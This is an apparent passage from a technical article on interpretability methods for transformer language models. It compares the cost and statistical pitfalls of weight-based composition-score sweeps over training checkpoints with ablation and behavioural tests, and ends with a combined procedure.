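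| Step for one score | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|
| form X | 64 × 64 × 768 = 3,145,728 |
| form G_Q X and X G_V | 2 × 64³ = 524,288 |
| multiply these entry by entry and add up | 64² = 4,096 |
| total | 3,674,112 |

Multiplying the total by 28,512 scores gives 1.05 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. The G matrices add about 2%.

Running the model uses each of about 124 million matrix entries once per token, so 1,000 tokens take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations. Attention between positions adds at most another 15%.

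| Model | Heads | Scores per checkpoint | Operations per sweep | Tokens the model could process instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 28,512 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 850 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 211,968 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 2,800 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 1,523,712 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 14,500 |

The last column grows because the number of head pairs rises with the square of the number of heads, while the work of a forward pass rises roughly in proportion to the number of heads. In a standard transformer with L layers, a sweep takes about 3 L² d_model³ operations and a forward pass takes about 24 L d_model² per token. A sweep therefore takes about as many operations as a forward pass over L × d_model / 8 tokens. Reusing the products shared by Llama-3-8B's grouped heads would roughly halve the work of its sweep.

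All these amounts are small for modern hardware. An A100, a data-centre graphics processor, can do at most 19.5 trillion single-precision operations per second, so the Llama sweep would take 11 seconds or somewhat more. Li ran all his experiments, including those on Llama-3-8B, on one A100.

Behavioural tests often use far more than 14,500 tokens. Li ran his models on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and the induction test in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. On Llama-3-8B, those batches would take about 9 and 35 times as much compute as a sweep. But a forward pass produces the attention patterns of all heads at once, and a much smaller batch is often enough to find a strong induction head.

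### Loading the checkpoints

Downloading the checkpoints can take longer than the sweeps themselves. Pythia-410m has about 405 million parameters, or 0.8 GB at two bytes each, so its 154 public checkpoints occupy about 125 GB. Downloading them at 100 MB per second takes 21 minutes. The 154 sweeps would take 16 seconds at the A100's peak speed, or a few minutes at a tenth of that speed.

Behavioural tests also have to load weights, and they need the whole model. A weight-only sweep needs only the attention matrices, which make up a quarter of Pythia-410m. Some file formats let a program read these matrices separately.

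The available public checkpoints limit a sweep more than computing time does. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how unembedding matrices develop, compared several checkpoint series. OLMo 2 has checkpoints from before step 1,000, but Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. The gaps in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 are too wide to date an early circuit with any measure.

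The checkpoint files also need to be checked. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. A weight-based measure would therefore give the same value at all three steps, which a reader could mistake for a stable circuit. The study found the duplication by comparing a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. Computing the hashes requires only one pass through each file.

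### Costlier ways to follow training

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using complexity estimates, which took around 200 hours on an A100 for their two-layer model, compared with about 6 hours to train it. Each estimate used 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps in total, so estimates for 13 checkpoints took more steps than the 50,000-step training run.

By the same arithmetic as before, the model's 192 composition scores take about 160 million operations per checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints, and scoring all of them would take less work than a single sweep of Pythia-410m. However, the complexity estimates can take less than 200 hours. For additional training runs, the team used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips. The estimates also respond to changes anywhere in the model, whereas composition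 scores cover only direct links between heads.

Ablation becomes expensive when researchers repeat it for every component. The table assumes a test on 10,000 tokens at one checkpoint of GPT-2 small.

| Method | Operations | Compared with a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| composition scores for all pairs | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| one run of the unedited model | 2.5 × 10¹² | 12 |
| removing each of the 144 heads in turn | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,700 |
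| cutting each of the 28,512 links in turn | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ | 340,000 |

Saving the results of the layers below each edit would reduce the last two figures. Gradient-based approximations can estimate all the effects from a few runs, though less accurately. Even so, a sweep is most useful for deciding which links to cut.

### The benefits of using no data

A weight-only sweep doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, and that choice can affect the result more than one might expect. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu classified heads in a GPT-2-sized model by where they attended from the last position of each sequence. When Xu repeated the test from five positions, only 7 of 9 previous-token heads and 11 of 14 heads that attend to their own position kept their labels throughout.

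Weights can also contain traces of behaviour that a sample of text rarely elicits. Yamagiwa and colleagues projected GPT-2 small's unembedding vectors onto the directions each head writes to, and found that the strongest tokens for L10H6 were largely political. They then tried to describe the heads from their outputs on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, but the results were not interpretable because most passages were unrelated to any given head's tokens. However, the projection alone couldn't show whether L10H6 makes political words more likely. They suggest that carefully designed prompts might help.

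The calculation is also repeatable, apart from rounding, if everyone uses the same file and corrections. This doesn't extend to new training runs. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with six random seeds, and his method selected a different set of heads for the same task each time. Researchers therefore can't check a pair's high score in one run by looking up the same head numbers in another.

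### Thousands of scores and no task

If all 28,512 scores in GPT-2 small came from unrelated heads, about 285 would pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Sweeping every public checkpoint of Pythia-410m gives 32.6 million scores, and more than 3,000 of those would pass by chance even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. A score doesn't show what task the link might serve, so it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for many of these false positives.

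The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5% in GPT-2 small, a score would need a p-value below 0.05/28,512, or about 1.8 in a million. Estimating a probability that small from random matrices takes at least 570,000 draws per pair. If each draw takes as much computation as a real score, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than are needed to cut every link on 10,000 tokens. Pairs with similar singular values could share random draws, which would reduce the total considerably.

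The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

p_k ≤ q k / m

The expected share of false positives among the accepted scores is then at most q, if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. With q = 0.1, a list of 300 pairs would contain up to about 30 false ones on average. Li used this correction when he compared his spectral measures with what heads do.

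Either correction is only as reliable as the baseline used to compute the p-values. Yamagiwa and colleagues recommend a baseline built from the model's own weights instead of random subspaces. One option would be to score the pairs in reverse, comparing the later head's output with the earlier head's keys. Information can't flow that way within a forward pass, so high scores would reflect directions that many heads share.

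False positives also come in clusters, because one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small is the source in 252 scores. Neighbouring checkpoints don't provide independent confirmation either, because their weights are nearly the same.

A narrow question avoids most of these problems. Li asked which of 60 earlier heads feeds a particular induction head and had named the expected one in advance, so that head had only a 1 in 60 probability of ranking first by chance.

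### What half a million tokens add

The recipe in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* starts with a spectrum, but takes it from what a head does on a fixed batch of text. For each head, Xu collects the output at one position in each of 2,000 sequences and puts these vectors in the rows of a matrix. He then calculates the matrix's effective rank, using the squares of the singular values, and calls it the participation ratio. A head that always writes in the same direction has a participation ratio of 1, and a head whose output varies with the text has a higher one. The recipe has three steps:

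1. Rank the heads by how far the ratio exceeds 1, added up over training with each interval weighted by the increase in the logarithm of the token count.
2. Measure how much each head attends to the position that matters for the task, compared with an average position. For induction, the usual cutoff is 50 times as much.
3. Remove the selected heads together, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

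One of the 51-million-parameter models learned to recall secret codes inserted into children's stories. Four of its 128 heads stood out in the ranking. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, whereas removing four other heads in the same layer had no effect. Xu says that this ranking needed no task labels, but he had already specified the task by using a batch of secret-code prompts and measuring the heads at the position where the model has to recall the code.

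The ranking did much worse in Pythia-410m, where the prompts tested induction. Only three of the eleven heads that passed the induction cutoff were among the 30 highest-ranked of the model's 384 heads. A random list of 30 would include about one of the eleven. Removing the six highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%, and removing all eleven induction heads lowered it to zero.

Xu ranks heads first because trying many attention patterns on every head creates a multiple-comparison problem. Here, though, only a screen of every head found the full circuit. A shortlist based on weights reduces false positives but could also exclude most of the heads that matter.

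The random controls need repeating too. In one test on Pythia 1B, removing a random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets averaged 8%, ranging from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find the cause. He recommends testing at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

### Combining weights and tests

For a circuit that nobody has described, the weights are a sensible place to start. Yamagiwa and colleagues identified L4H7 as an identity head this way, guessing its role from the weights before they ran the model to confirm it. A fuller version of this procedure would be:

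1. Hash the files, correct the weights, and sweep about 20 checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each later head, find the sources whose scores rise furthest above a matched baseline. Fix a list of, say, 50 links before looking at any behaviour.
3. Run the model on a small, varied batch at the checkpoints where those scores change, and record the attention of every head. Restricting this step to the shortlist would save almost nothing and could hide heads that the sweep missed.
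4. Cut the 50 links one at a time on new text, along with several random sets of links between the same layers. Not counting the controls, this takes 1/570 of the work of cutting all 28,512.
5. Repeat the search on a model trained with another seed, and compare the roles of the heads instead of their numbers.

For a known behaviour such as induction, running the model should come before comparing weights. A short run on repeated random tokens identifies the induction heads directly. Composition scores can then rank the earlier heads that might feed them, leaving only a few links to cut.
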